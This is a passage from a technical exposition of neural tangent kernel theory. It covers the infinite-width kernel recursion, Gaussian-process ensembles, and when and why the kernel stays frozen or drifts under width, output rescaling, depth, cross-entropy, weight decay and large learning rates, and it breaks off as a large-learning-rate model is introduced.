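The input to a neuron's nonlinear function is a sum over many random weights, so across the neurons of a wide layer these sums have a Gaussian distribution. Let $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')$ be the covariance of the sums in layer $\ell$ for the inputs $x$ and $x'$. Without constant offsets, and in the scaling that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, the recursion starts from $\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x') = x\cdot x'$ and continues with

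$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = c\;\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big], \qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = c\;\mathbb E\big[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)\big].$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ supplies their variances and covariance. The constant $c$ keeps the activations at the same size from layer to layer and equals 2 for ReLU. The kernel then follows from $\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}$ and

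$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)} = \Theta^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)} .$$

Each step adds the contribution of a new last layer, $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$, and multiplies the contributions of all earlier layers by $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$, because the slopes of the neurons above an earlier layer scale the effect of any change in it. A network with $L$ hidden layers has the kernel $\Theta^{(L+1)}$.

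For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, the dot product $x\cdot x'$ is 0.5. With one hidden ReLU layer, $\Sigma^{(2)} \approx 0.609$ and $\dot\Sigma^{(2)} = \tfrac23$, so the kernel value is $0.5\cdot\tfrac23 + 0.609 \approx 0.942$. The kernel value of either input with itself is 2. A second hidden layer raises these kernel values to about 1.35 and 3.

Arora and colleagues extended the recursion to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. The calculation then requires a covariance for every pair of positions, one from each image, or about a million numbers per layer for two 32-by-32-pixel images.

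The law of large numbers fixes only the initial kernel. A separate argument, based on the small Hessian, shows that training barely changes it.

### How the function moves when each parameter barely does

In a wide network with a frozen kernel, each weight moves very little, but the outputs still reach their targets because a great many tiny weight changes all push the output in the same direction.

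In the network $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j a_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ with $n = 10{,}000$ neurons, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is about $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$. Gradient flow on a single training example moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so each weight moves by about 0.01, from an initial size of about 1. One such move changes the output by about $0.01\times0.01 = 0.0001$. All the moves push the output toward its target, so 10,000 of them change it by about 1. Moves of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 0.01.

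The corrections that are nonlinear in the parameters remain small. The second derivative for each input weight is also about 0.01, and multiplying it by the square of the weight's change gives $0.01\times 0.01^2 = 10^{-6}$. Even if these corrections all had the same sign, their total over 10,000 neurons would be 0.01.

Liu and colleagues argue that the kernel stays constant because the network has little curvature over the distance the parameters move, and not, as is commonly said, because the parameters hardly move. Each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$, but the total distance is the square root of the sum of $n$ squared moves, each about $1/n$, so it is of order one. It cannot be smaller, because the gradient has bounded length, so changing an output by a fixed amount requires moving at least a fixed distance. Individual weights do move little, as the common explanation assumes. In ReLU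 networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found that the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as $1/\sqrt n$, and in the matrices between them as $1/n$.

### The trained ensemble as a Gaussian process

The kernel has a deterministic limit at infinite width, but the initial function stays random. By the central limit theorem, the function becomes a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma^{(L+1)}$, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

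The formula for $f_t(x)$ is linear in the initial outputs, and a linear function of Gaussian variables plus a constant is again Gaussian. If we train many wide networks on the same data from independent initial weights, their outputs therefore form a Gaussian process at every training time. The mean is the prediction that starts from $f_0=0$, which at long times is kernel regression. The long-time variance at $x$ is

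$$\Sigma(x,x) - 2\,\mathbf k^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf s + \mathbf k^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf S\,\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf k ,$$

where $\mathbf S$ and $\mathbf s$ contain the initial covariances among the training outputs and between them and the output at $x$. Lee and colleagues checked the predicted mean and variance against 100 trained networks of width 8,192 and found close agreement throughout training.

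This spread resembles the uncertainty in Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution over functions and conditions it on the data. The two are usually different. A Bayesian who takes the random initial network as the prior uses only the covariance $\Sigma$. The trained ensemble starts with a spread given by $\Sigma$ but learns with the kernel $\Theta$. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network above, with a single training example whose target is $y$ and a new input at 60 degrees to it, the results are:

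| | Mean at the new input | Variance at the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ensemble | $0.471\,y$ | 0.648 |
| Bayesian inference | $0.609\,y$ | 0.629 |

The two agree if one trains only the last layer, because the kernel is then $\Sigma$. When all layers learn, Lee and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is in general not the posterior distribution of any probabilistic model. The spread of such an ensemble therefore measures how much the predictions depend on the initial weights, and can't be taken as a calibrated estimate of uncertainty about the target.

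### What a nonzero initial function costs

A user normally trains one network, and its predictions include a remainder of its initial function. Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that, when the initial function has mean zero, the expected squared error is the error of a network that starts from zero plus the expected square of this remainder, because the terms that mix the two average to zero. In the table's example, the remainder adds 0.648, the variance of the ensemble, to the expected squared error at the new input. Averaging the predictions of many networks would remove most of this added error.

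Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose antisymmetric initialisation, which makes a single network's initial output exactly zero. The method uses two copies of the network with the same initial weights and takes the difference of their outputs, divided by $\sqrt2$. The initial kernel is the same as for one copy. In their experiments this sped up training and improved generalisation, including in networks outside the frozen-kernel regime. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes the method more generally as a way to control which solution gradient descent reaches.

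Arora and colleagues instead multiply the network's output by a small number, 0.05 in their experiments. This makes the initial function 20 times smaller and the kernel 400 times smaller. The smaller kernel slows training at a given learning rate, but the kernel regression term stays the same because the factor of 400 cancels between $\mathbf k$ and $\mathbf K^{-1}$.

How much the initial function costs as the training set grows depends on how rough it is. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, show that starting from $f_0$ and learning a target function $f^*$ gives the same error, at any stopping time, as starting from zero and learning $f^* - f_0$. For fully connected ReLU networks, the random $f_0$ is very rough by the standard of the kernel, so this difference is hard to learn even when $f^*$ is smooth. With $d$ input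 dimensions and $m$ noisy examples, they find that the squared error falls no faster than about $m^{-3/(d+3)}$. (Their proof of this lower limit assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.)

For $d=10$, halving the error at this rate takes about 20 times as much data. If the network's initial output is zero, the bound for a target in the kernel's function space implies that about 4 times as much data is enough. In experiments with 5 and 10 input dimensions, error fell more slowly for networks with ordinary random initialisation than for networks whose initial output was zero.

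Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence against the frozen-kernel theory as an account of real networks. For images with 784 pixels, the exponent is about 0.004, so more data would hardly help, yet ordinary networks with random initial functions learn such images well. The argument has some force, but the rate applies in the limit of infinitely many examples. With a finite training set, the error also depends on the size of the initial function, and a small one can add little error even if its contribution falls very slowly.

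## What keeps the kernel nearly constant, and what makes it drift?

The kernel of a finite network usually changes at least a little as it trains, so the closed-form solution is an approximation. Its accuracy depends on how curved the network's output is as a function of the parameters, and on how far the parameters move during training.

### Curvature times distance

Write $g_t(x)$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$. The kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so its change has two parts:

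$$K_t(x,x')-K_0(x,x') = \big(g_t(x)-g_0(x)\big)\cdot g_t(x') + g_0(x)\cdot\big(g_t(x')-g_0(x')\big).$$

The Hessian gives the rate at which a gradient changes as the parameters move. If its largest absolute eigenvalue stays below $\epsilon$, moving the parameters a distance $R$ changes each gradient by at most $\epsilon R$. If the gradients also have length at most $G$, then

$$|K_t(x,x')-K_0(x,x')| \le 2\,G\,\epsilon R .$$

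Since $K_0(x,x)$ is about $G^2$, the relative change is at most about $2\epsilon R/G$.

The distance depends on how much the output has to change. Correcting a residual $r$ on one example takes a distance of at least $|r|/G$, and a nearly linear model moves about that far. Substituting this for $R$ gives a relative kernel change of at most about $2\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = |r|\,\frac{\epsilon}{G^2}.$$

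Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, obtain the same ratio by comparing the relative fall in the loss with the relative change in the gradient over one small gradient step. When $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, training is lazy, meaning that the loss falls substantially before the gradient has changed much.

In the two-parameter network $f = ab$ with target 1, the Hessian of $f$ has eigenvalues $\pm1$ and $G^2 = a^2+b^2$. Starting from $(1,0)$, $\kappa = 1$ and the kernel more than doubled during training. Starting from $(10,0)$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and the kernel rose by 0.02%, well below the estimated limit of 2%. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training but, as Chizat and colleagues point out, not necessary.

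### Why width lowers the curvature

Liu and colleagues work out the curvature for a network with one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input and fixed output weights $a_j=\pm1$. The first and second derivatives with respect to the input weights are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,a_j\,\phi'(w_jx)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,a_j\,\phi''(w_jx)\,x^2 .$$

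Each weight affects only its own neuron, so the mixed second derivatives are zero and the Hessian is diagonal. Its largest absolute eigenvalue is therefore its largest absolute entry, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The gradient's squared length is a sum of $n$ terms of order $1/n$, so the gradient's length is of order 1.

The difference arises because the neurons' effects on the output add up, while their curvatures do not reinforce each other in this way, since a step of fixed length spread across all the neurons moves each one only slightly. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, the curvature is about 0.01, so moving the parameters a distance of 1 changes the kernel by at most about 2%.

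In a deeper network, a weight affects many neurons in the layers above it, and the Hessian is no longer diagonal. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian's size depends on the largest effect of any single hidden neuron on the output, while the gradient's size depends on the square root of the sum of the squared effects. If $n$ neurons each have an effect of about $1/\sqrt n$, the curvature is low because no single neuron affects the output much. The largest effect is then only about $1/\sqrt n$, while the square root of the sum of the squared effects is about 1.

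### What this guarantees at finite width

Low curvature keeps the kernel nearly constant only if training ends within a limited distance of the initial parameters. For the square loss, we can show that it does by using $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix on the training inputs.

1. As long as the kernel matrix has changed by less than $\lambda_{\min}/2$, its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_{\min}/2$, so the residuals shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t/2}$.
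2. The speed of the parameters is at most proportional to the size of the residuals. The total distance is therefore finite, and at most proportional to $\|\mathbf r_0\|/\lambda_{\min}$.
3. In a wide enough network, this distance times the curvature is too small to change the kernel matrix by $\lambda_{\min}/2$. The kernel therefore never reaches the limit assumed in step 1.

Lee and colleagues prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps. They assume a fully connected network with $n$ neurons in every hidden layer, the square loss and an infinite-width kernel matrix with $\lambda_{\min}>0$. The learning rate must be below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, because larger steps can change the kernel even in wide networks. Then, with probability close to 1 over the initial weights, these quantities stay of order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training:

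- the gap between the outputs of the network and of its linearised model, at any input of length at most 1;
- the change in the kernel matrix;
- the distance the parameters have moved, divided by $\sqrt n$.

Dividing by $\sqrt n$ makes the last quantity a relative change. In the one-hidden-layer network, for example, the initial parameter vector has length of order $\sqrt n$.

If $\lambda_{\min}>0$, training can correct every pattern of errors. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2022) prove a result for the linearised version of a network with one hidden layer, with only the input weights trained. For random inputs on a sphere, the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero once the parameters outnumber the examples by a logarithmic factor. The linearised model can then fit the data, but the original network's kernel may still change during training.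 Proofs that it stays constant usually assume a width that grows as a power of the number of examples.

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is an upper bound. In the digit experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that the kernel change after about 131,000 steps fell with width almost as fast as $1/n$. A possible reason is that, to first order in the one-hidden-layer formula, each neuron changes the kernel by an amount of order $n^{-3/2}$, with a sign that depends on its random output weight $a_j$. If all $n$ changes had the same sign, they would add up to about $1/\sqrt n$, but with random signs they mostly cancel and leave about $1/n$.

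The initial kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by about $1/\sqrt n$, more than it changes during training. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues predicted the training of finite networks more accurately with the measured initial kernel than with the infinite-width formula. Their predictions were close even for a residual network, a type of image model, with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At a given width, however, the error grew with the number of training examples.

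### Multiplying the output by a large number

Increasing the width makes $\kappa$ small, but so does scaling up the model's output. Chizat and colleagues take a smooth model $h(\theta)$ of any size and train $f = \alpha h$ for a large constant $\alpha$. They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, since training would otherwise speed up by that factor. If the initial output is zero, $h$ has to change by only $y/\alpha$ to reach a target $y$. The parameters then move a distance of order $1/\alpha$, and over that distance even a strongly curved function is nearly linear.

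The two-parameter network shows the effect without being wide. With $f = \alpha ab$ and the rescaled loss, the kernel in the output equation is still $a^2+b^2$, which now equals $\sqrt{c^2+4f^2/\alpha^2}$. When training starts from $(1,0)$ with target 1, the kernel rises from 1 to 2.24 if $\alpha=1$, to 1.02 if $\alpha=10$, and to 1.0002 if $\alpha=100$.

For a rescaled model,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|\alpha h(\theta_0) - \mathbf y\|\,\frac{\epsilon}{G^2},$$

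where $\epsilon$ and $G$ refer to $h$ before rescaling. The initial output must be zero or very small, because otherwise $\alpha h(\theta_0)$ grows along with $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ stops falling. Antisymmetric initialisation meets this condition exactly. The multiplier of 0.05 that Arora and colleagues used to shrink the initial function works against laziness, since with a small initial output it makes $\kappa$ about 20 times larger. If $\kappa$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, compensating for this takes about 400 times the width.

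Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a multiplier. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without offsets, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100. This corresponds to $\alpha = 100$, provided that the initial output stays small.

Chizat and colleagues prove several guarantees for models that start from zero output:

- Over any fixed training time, the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by an amount of order $1/\alpha$. For a general smooth loss, the constant may grow exponentially with the training time.
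- If the loss is strongly convex, as the square loss is, and the smallest kernel eigenvalue is positive, the difference stays of order $1/\alpha$ for all time and training reaches the global minimum.
- If the model has too few parameters to fit every target, training for large $\alpha$ still converges, but generally only to a local minimum. Parameters further away may fit better.

Liu and colleagues object that rescaling doesn't explain why wide networks have constant kernels. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the targets by $\alpha$, which makes the required change small. A standard wide network has initial outputs and residuals of order 1, and its $\kappa$ is small because its curvature is small compared with its squared gradient. This is a fair description of the difference, but width alone is not sufficient either. For a one-hidden-layer network whose sum over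 neurons has the multiplier $\alpha(n)$, Chizat and colleagues find that, on average over random initial weights with mean-zero output, $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(n)} .$$

With the usual multiplier $1/\sqrt n$, both terms vanish as the width grows. With $1/n$, the second term stays of order 1, and even an infinitely wide network can keep learning features.

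A constant kernel can also hurt performance. Chizat and colleagues trained ReLU networks to learn the function computed by a three-neuron network with 100-dimensional inputs. As they increased the size of the initial weights, the test error rose until it matched that of the linearised model. Convolutional networks for images also lost accuracy as their training became lazy. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of such networks in practice.

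### How long the approximation lasts

The guarantee for all time requires a positive smallest eigenvalue, and its constant worsens as that eigenvalue shrinks. Real training problems often have very slow error patterns, so a bound that ignores the eigenvalues is also useful. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, give one for the square loss under gradient flow. Let $L_0$ be the initial loss, and let $\epsilon$ again be a curvature bound for $h$ before rescaling. At training time $T$,

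$$\|\mathbf f_T - \mathbf f_T^{\text{lin}}\| \;\le\; \frac{6\,\epsilon\, T L_0}{\alpha},$$

provided that the curvature bound holds out to a distance of $\sqrt{TL_0}/\alpha$ from the starting point. The earlier bound by Chizat and colleagues was of order $T^2/\alpha$. To keep the error below a fixed level $\delta$, one can therefore train for a time of order $\alpha\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\alpha\delta}$.

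The proof starts with the distance the parameters move. Under the rescaled gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\alpha^2\|d\theta/dt\|^2$. The loss cannot fall by more than $L_0$, so the integral of the squared speed is at most $L_0/\alpha^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\| \le \int_0^T \Big\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\Big\|\,dt \le \sqrt{T\int_0^T\Big\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2dt} \le \frac{\sqrt{TL_0}}{\alpha}.$$

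The gradients of $h$ therefore change by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{TL_0}/\alpha$.

The remaining step is to bound how much this change affects the solution. With one parameter and one example, the kernel is $g^2$ and the residual decays as $e^{-g^2T}$. The derivative of this factor with respect to $g$ is $-2gT\,e^{-g^2T}$, which is at most about $0.86\sqrt T$ in size for any $g$. If $g$ is large, the residual is already close to zero and a small change in the kernel makes little difference, while if $g$ is small, a small change in $g$ hardly affects $g^2$. Boix-Adserà and Littwin prove a matrix version of this estimate, in which changing the gradients by $B$ changes the matrix exponential by at most $2\|B\|\sqrt T$.

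Multiplying the two factors of $\sqrt T$ gives an error proportional to $T/\alpha$. This simplified argument compares the initial kernel with a kernel fixed at its final value. The full proof handles a continuously changing kernel by treating training as a product of many short exponentials, each with its own kernel.

A model with a single parameter $w$ shows that the rate cannot be improved in general. Take

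$$h(w) = aw + \tfrac12 bw^2, \qquad w_0=0, \qquad a = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}, \qquad b = \epsilon .$$

Its squared derivative is $(a+bw)^2 = a^2+2bh$. Writing $f = \alpha h$, the output equation and its linearised version are

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \Big(a^2+\frac{2bf}{\alpha}\Big)(y-f), \qquad \frac{df^{\text{lin}}}{dt} = a^2\,(y-f^{\text{lin}}) .$$

The kernel grows as the output rises, so the model learns faster than its linearisation. The choice $a = 1/\sqrt T$ makes learning slow enough that the linearised model has covered only 63% of the distance to its target at time $T$, which leaves time for the difference to build up. For $y=1$, $b=1$ and $T=100$, solving both equations gives:

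| $\alpha$ | Output at $T=100$ | Linearised output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.864 | 0.632 | 0.232 |

While the gap is small, it grows in proportion to $T/\alpha$. The output equation remains closed because the current output determines the current kernel. A function-space description therefore still works in this example, even though the frozen kernel fails.

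The bound also applies to wide networks. Width does not make training lazy under the multiplier $1/n$. The usual multiplier, $1/\sqrt n$, is $\sqrt n$ times as large, so Boix-Adserà and Littwin treat a standard one-hidden-layer network as a rescaled model with $\alpha=\sqrt n$. This gives an error of order $T/\sqrt n$, so training ten times as long with the same guarantee requires 100 times the width. Lee and colleagues get an error that stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ for all time, which is consistent with this bound because their constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue. Boix-Adserà and Littwin's bound requires a smooth nonlinear function, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

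### Depth comparable to width

All these rates in $n$ assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. Existing proofs require much more width for deeper networks. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) cites one requirement that grows as the sixth power of depth, so doubling the depth requires 64 times the width, and another that grows exponentially with depth. These widths suffice for the proofs but may be far larger than necessary.

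Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, instead let depth and width grow together, with a fixed ratio $\rho$ of depth to width. They study fully connected ReLU networks whose initial weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. The value of $\sigma_w^2$ determines how gradients change as they pass back through the layers:

- below 2, in the ordered phase, gradients shrink with depth;
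- above 2, in the chaotic phase, they grow;
- at 2, the edge of chaos, they keep their typical size.

The constant $c=2$ in the earlier recursion for the infinite-width kernel corresponds to the edge of chaos.

With finite width, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by a slightly random factor. Averaging over $n$ neurons makes the fluctuation in each layer small, but the fluctuations compound over the layers. A factor such as $(1+c/n)$ for each layer, where $c$ is a constant, grows to about $e^{c\rho}$ over the whole network. Seleznova and Kutyniok measure the result by the ratio $\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)^2]/\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)]^2$, which equals 1 if the initial kernel is not random. In the chaotic phase, the ratio tends to

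$$\frac{e^{5\rho}}{2\rho}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\rho}}{4\rho}\Big).$$

This ratio is about 1.4 when the depth is a tenth of the width, 6.9 when it is half the width, and 56 when the two are equal. Even at a tenth, the kernel's standard deviation across initialisations is about two-thirds of its mean. At the edge of chaos the ratio also grows exponentially with $\rho$, and it approaches the same formula if the input dimension is small compared with the width. In the ordered phase the ratio tends to 1.

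A function-space description is still possible when the initial kernel is random, because one can measure the kernel of a particular network. But in deep networks the kernel can also change during training. The expected relative change of $K(x,x)$ in the first step of gradient descent tends to infinity in the chaotic phase and to zero in the ordered phase, and at the edge of chaos it grows exponentially with $\rho$. The kernel of such a deep network can therefore stay nearly constant only in the ordered phase.

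This stability comes with slower training. With layers of equal width, the average contribution of the weights to $K_0(x,x)$ is proportional to $(\sigma_w^2/2)^{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of layers of weights. For $\sigma_w^2=1.8$ and $L=100$, this contribution is about 34,000 times smaller than at the edge of chaos, so training the weights at the same learning rate would be extremely slow.

Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies every kernel value by $\alpha^2$, so it does not reduce the initial kernel's randomness relative to its mean. It can still keep a measured kernel constant during training by shortening the distance the parameters move.

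### Cross-entropy without a stopping time

With cross-entropy, the argument fails at the step that limits how far the parameters move. With a frozen kernel, the outputs keep growing as the logarithm of time, as in the earlier calculation for a single example, and so does the distance the parameters move.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, study what happens if one fixes the width and trains forever. They consider fully connected and residual ReLU networks under gradient flow. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above a positive constant, every training output grows without limit, and so do the parameters. They then prove that, for any initial parameters, there are inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

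$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,|K_t(x,x')-K(x,x')| \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_0}{2m^2},$$

where $K$ is the infinite-width kernel, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix on the training inputs and $m$ is the number of examples. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed closer than this everywhere, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above $\lambda_0/2$, and the outputs and parameters would have to grow without limit. Yu and colleagues show that such growth is incompatible with a kernel that stays so close to its limit.

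This bound gives a minimum departure of the kernel from its limit. The minimum can be very small. With 1,000 examples, it is $\lambda_0$ divided by two million. But it does not shrink as the network gets wider, so no finite width keeps the kernel arbitrarily close to its limit for all time. Despite the paper's title, the bound does not imply that the kernel grows to infinity.

The departure may take an extremely long time to matter. In the network $f=ab$, the kernel is $\sqrt{c^2+4f^2}$, which grows without limit as $f$ grows. If training starts from $(10,0)$, where $c=100$, the kernel has risen by 41% when the output reaches 50. With the two-class loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the output takes more than $10^{19}$ units of time to reach 50, but less than two to pass 5. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work found that the frozen-kernel description holds when the training time is fixed and the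 width grows. The two results are compatible because they take the limits in different orders.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, which many practitioners use by default, adds a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and pulls every parameter towards zero. In a one-hidden-layer network, the initial parameter vector has length of order $\sqrt n$, so substantial shrinkage moves the parameters a distance of order $\sqrt n$ instead of order 1. Multiplying this distance by a curvature of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives a kernel change of order 1 at any width.

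Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, calculate the change for networks in which multiplying all the weights by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^k$. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no offsets, $k=2$. The gradient of such a network scales as $s^{k-1}$ and its kernel as $s^{2(k-1)}$. At infinite width, weight decay shrinks the weights by $s=e^{-\gamma t}$, while fitting the data hardly affects the kernel. The result is

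$$K_t(x,x') = e^{-2(k-1)\gamma t}\,K_0(x,x'),$$

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -e^{-2(k-1)\gamma t}\sum_{i=1}^m K_0(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t(x_i)} - k\gamma f_t(x),$$

where $L$ is the loss without the penalty. The kernel is no longer frozen, but it changes in a known way. The outputs and the elapsed time together form a closed description, so the extra state is a clock. The derivation relies on a conjecture about how derivatives of networks scale with width. Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for polynomial nonlinear functions in 2020, and numerical checks support it for common ones.

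For one example with $K_0=1$, target 1, initial output 0, $k=2$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the output rises to 0.98 by time 8, then falls to 0.60 by time 196 and to 0.06 by time 400. It falls because the pull towards the data weakens as the kernel shrinks, while the pull towards zero remains. For the square loss, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari prove that the output always decays to zero if $k>1$.

Finite networks usually keep some of what they have learned, but some of the predicted behaviour appears in practice. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found that fully connected, convolutional and residual image classifiers reached their best test accuracy after a number of steps proportional to $1/\gamma$. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that, with enough feature learning, the kernel and output settle at nonzero values instead of collapsing, even at infinite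 width.

Larger initial weights delay the departure from kernel training. If we multiply the initial weights by $s$, weight decay at rate $\gamma$ returns them to their ordinary size after a time of about $(\log s)/\gamma$, which is about 460 for $s=100$ and $\gamma=0.01$. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that, for large $s$, kernel training lasts at least about this long, because the parameter vector shrinks while its direction hardly changes. The paper uses the later departure from kernel training to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later.

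Penalising the distance from the starting point, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, avoids the problem. In the linearised model, this penalty only adds the term $-\gamma(f_t-f_0)$ to the output equation, and the kernel stays frozen. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the natural penalty for kernel training, because it measures the size of the change in the function as well as in the parameters. In the same example, the final output with this penalty is 0.99.

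Ordinary weight decay may nevertheless be the better choice in practice. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it improved the performance of every architecture tested by 1–2%, and that it could make even wide networks deviate from their kernel predictions. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) proves that kernel-like behaviour can also survive weight decay under noisy gradient descent with a suitable output scaling.

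### Nonlinear outputs and narrow layers

Some architectures have high curvature at any width. If the output is $\tilde f = \psi(f)$, where $f$ is a wide network with a linear output layer, its Hessian is

$$\nabla^2_\theta \tilde f = \psi'(f)\,\nabla^2_\theta f + \psi''(f)\,\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top .$$

The first term vanishes as the width grows. The second has an eigenvalue $\psi''(f)\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$, which stays of order 1, so the kernel changes even though each weight barely moves. As with the softmax earlier, this change in the kernel is harmless for a function-space description if $\psi$ has positive slope.

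A narrow layer causes a more serious failure. Suppose a wide network feeds into a single linear neuron with value $u(x)$, and a trainable weight $v$ connects that neuron to the output, so $f(x)=v\,u(x)$. The mixed second derivatives with respect to $v$ and the other parameters are the entries of $\nabla_\theta u$, which has length of order 1. If $K^u$ is the frozen kernel of the wide part, the kernel of the whole network is

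$$K_t(x,x') = v_t^2\,K^u(x,x') + u_t(x)\,u_t(x').$$

This is the earlier two-parameter network with one parameter replaced by a wide network. The same output with a different $v$ generally gives a different kernel, so the outputs alone no longer form a closed description. Adding the single number $v$ closes it, as long as $v$ is not zero.

Neither failure prevents the network from fitting its data. Liu and colleagues construct a wide network with a nonlinear output and prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss even though the kernel changes substantially. Fast convergence requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero, but the kernel can otherwise change.

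### Conditions, guarantees and failures

| Condition | Guarantee | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wide hidden layers with the usual scaling, smooth nonlinear function, linear output | Curvature of order $1/\sqrt n$ and gradient of order 1 | A nonlinear output or narrow layer keeps the curvature of order 1 |
| Square loss, positive smallest eigenvalue, fixed depth, learning rate below the threshold | Output gap and kernel change of order $1/\sqrt n$ for all time | If some error patterns are very slow, the known bound for smooth one-hidden-layer networks grows as $T/\sqrt n$ |
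| Smooth model with zero initial output, multiplied by a large $\alpha$; square loss | Output gap of order $T/\alpha$ at any width | A large initial output, or a training time comparable to $\alpha$ |
| Depth much smaller than width | Initial kernel close to its infinite-width value, with little change in training | At the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, deep networks have random kernels that change in the first step |
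| Loss with its minimum at finite outputs | Parameters can stop after a finite distance | Under endless cross-entropy training, the kernel departs from its limit by an amount that width cannot remove |
| No penalty pulling the parameters away from $\theta_0$ | Distance of order 1 | Weight decay moves the parameters a distance of order $\sqrt n$ and shrinks the kernel over a time of order $1/\gamma$ |

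## What changes with large learning rates, momentum and Adam?

Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes finite steps, often large ones, and usually relies on an optimiser that also uses earlier gradients. Finite steps alone cause little difficulty, because the frozen-kernel solution also has a discrete-step form. The frozen-kernel description starts to fail when the learning rate is so large that errors grow before they shrink.

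### What a finite step adds

Let $\chi_i = \partial L/\partial f(x_i)$ be the loss derivative on example $i$. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i \chi_i \nabla f(x_i)$, and a Taylor expansion gives the change in the output at $x$:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\chi_i + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\chi_i\chi_j\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\,\nabla^2 f(x)\,\nabla f(x_j) + \dots$$

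The outputs and the kernel do not in general determine the second term, or the later terms with still higher derivatives.

For one example with residual $r$, gradient length $G$ and curvature at most $\epsilon$, the second term is at most $\tfrac12\eta|r|\epsilon$ times the first. The linearised model is stable only for $\eta < 2/G^2$, and at that limit this bound becomes $|r|\epsilon/G^2$, which is the $\kappa$ that measured how lazy training is. In a wide network with a residual of order 1, $\kappa$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the second term is negligible at first. It becomes important if the residual grows to about $\sqrt n$, which happens when $\eta$ is above the limit.

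### A model with an exact two-variable description

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analyse a network simple enough to solve with finite steps. It has $n$ linear hidden neurons, with input weights $u$ and output weights $v$, and trains on one example with input 1 and target 0. The output and the kernel are

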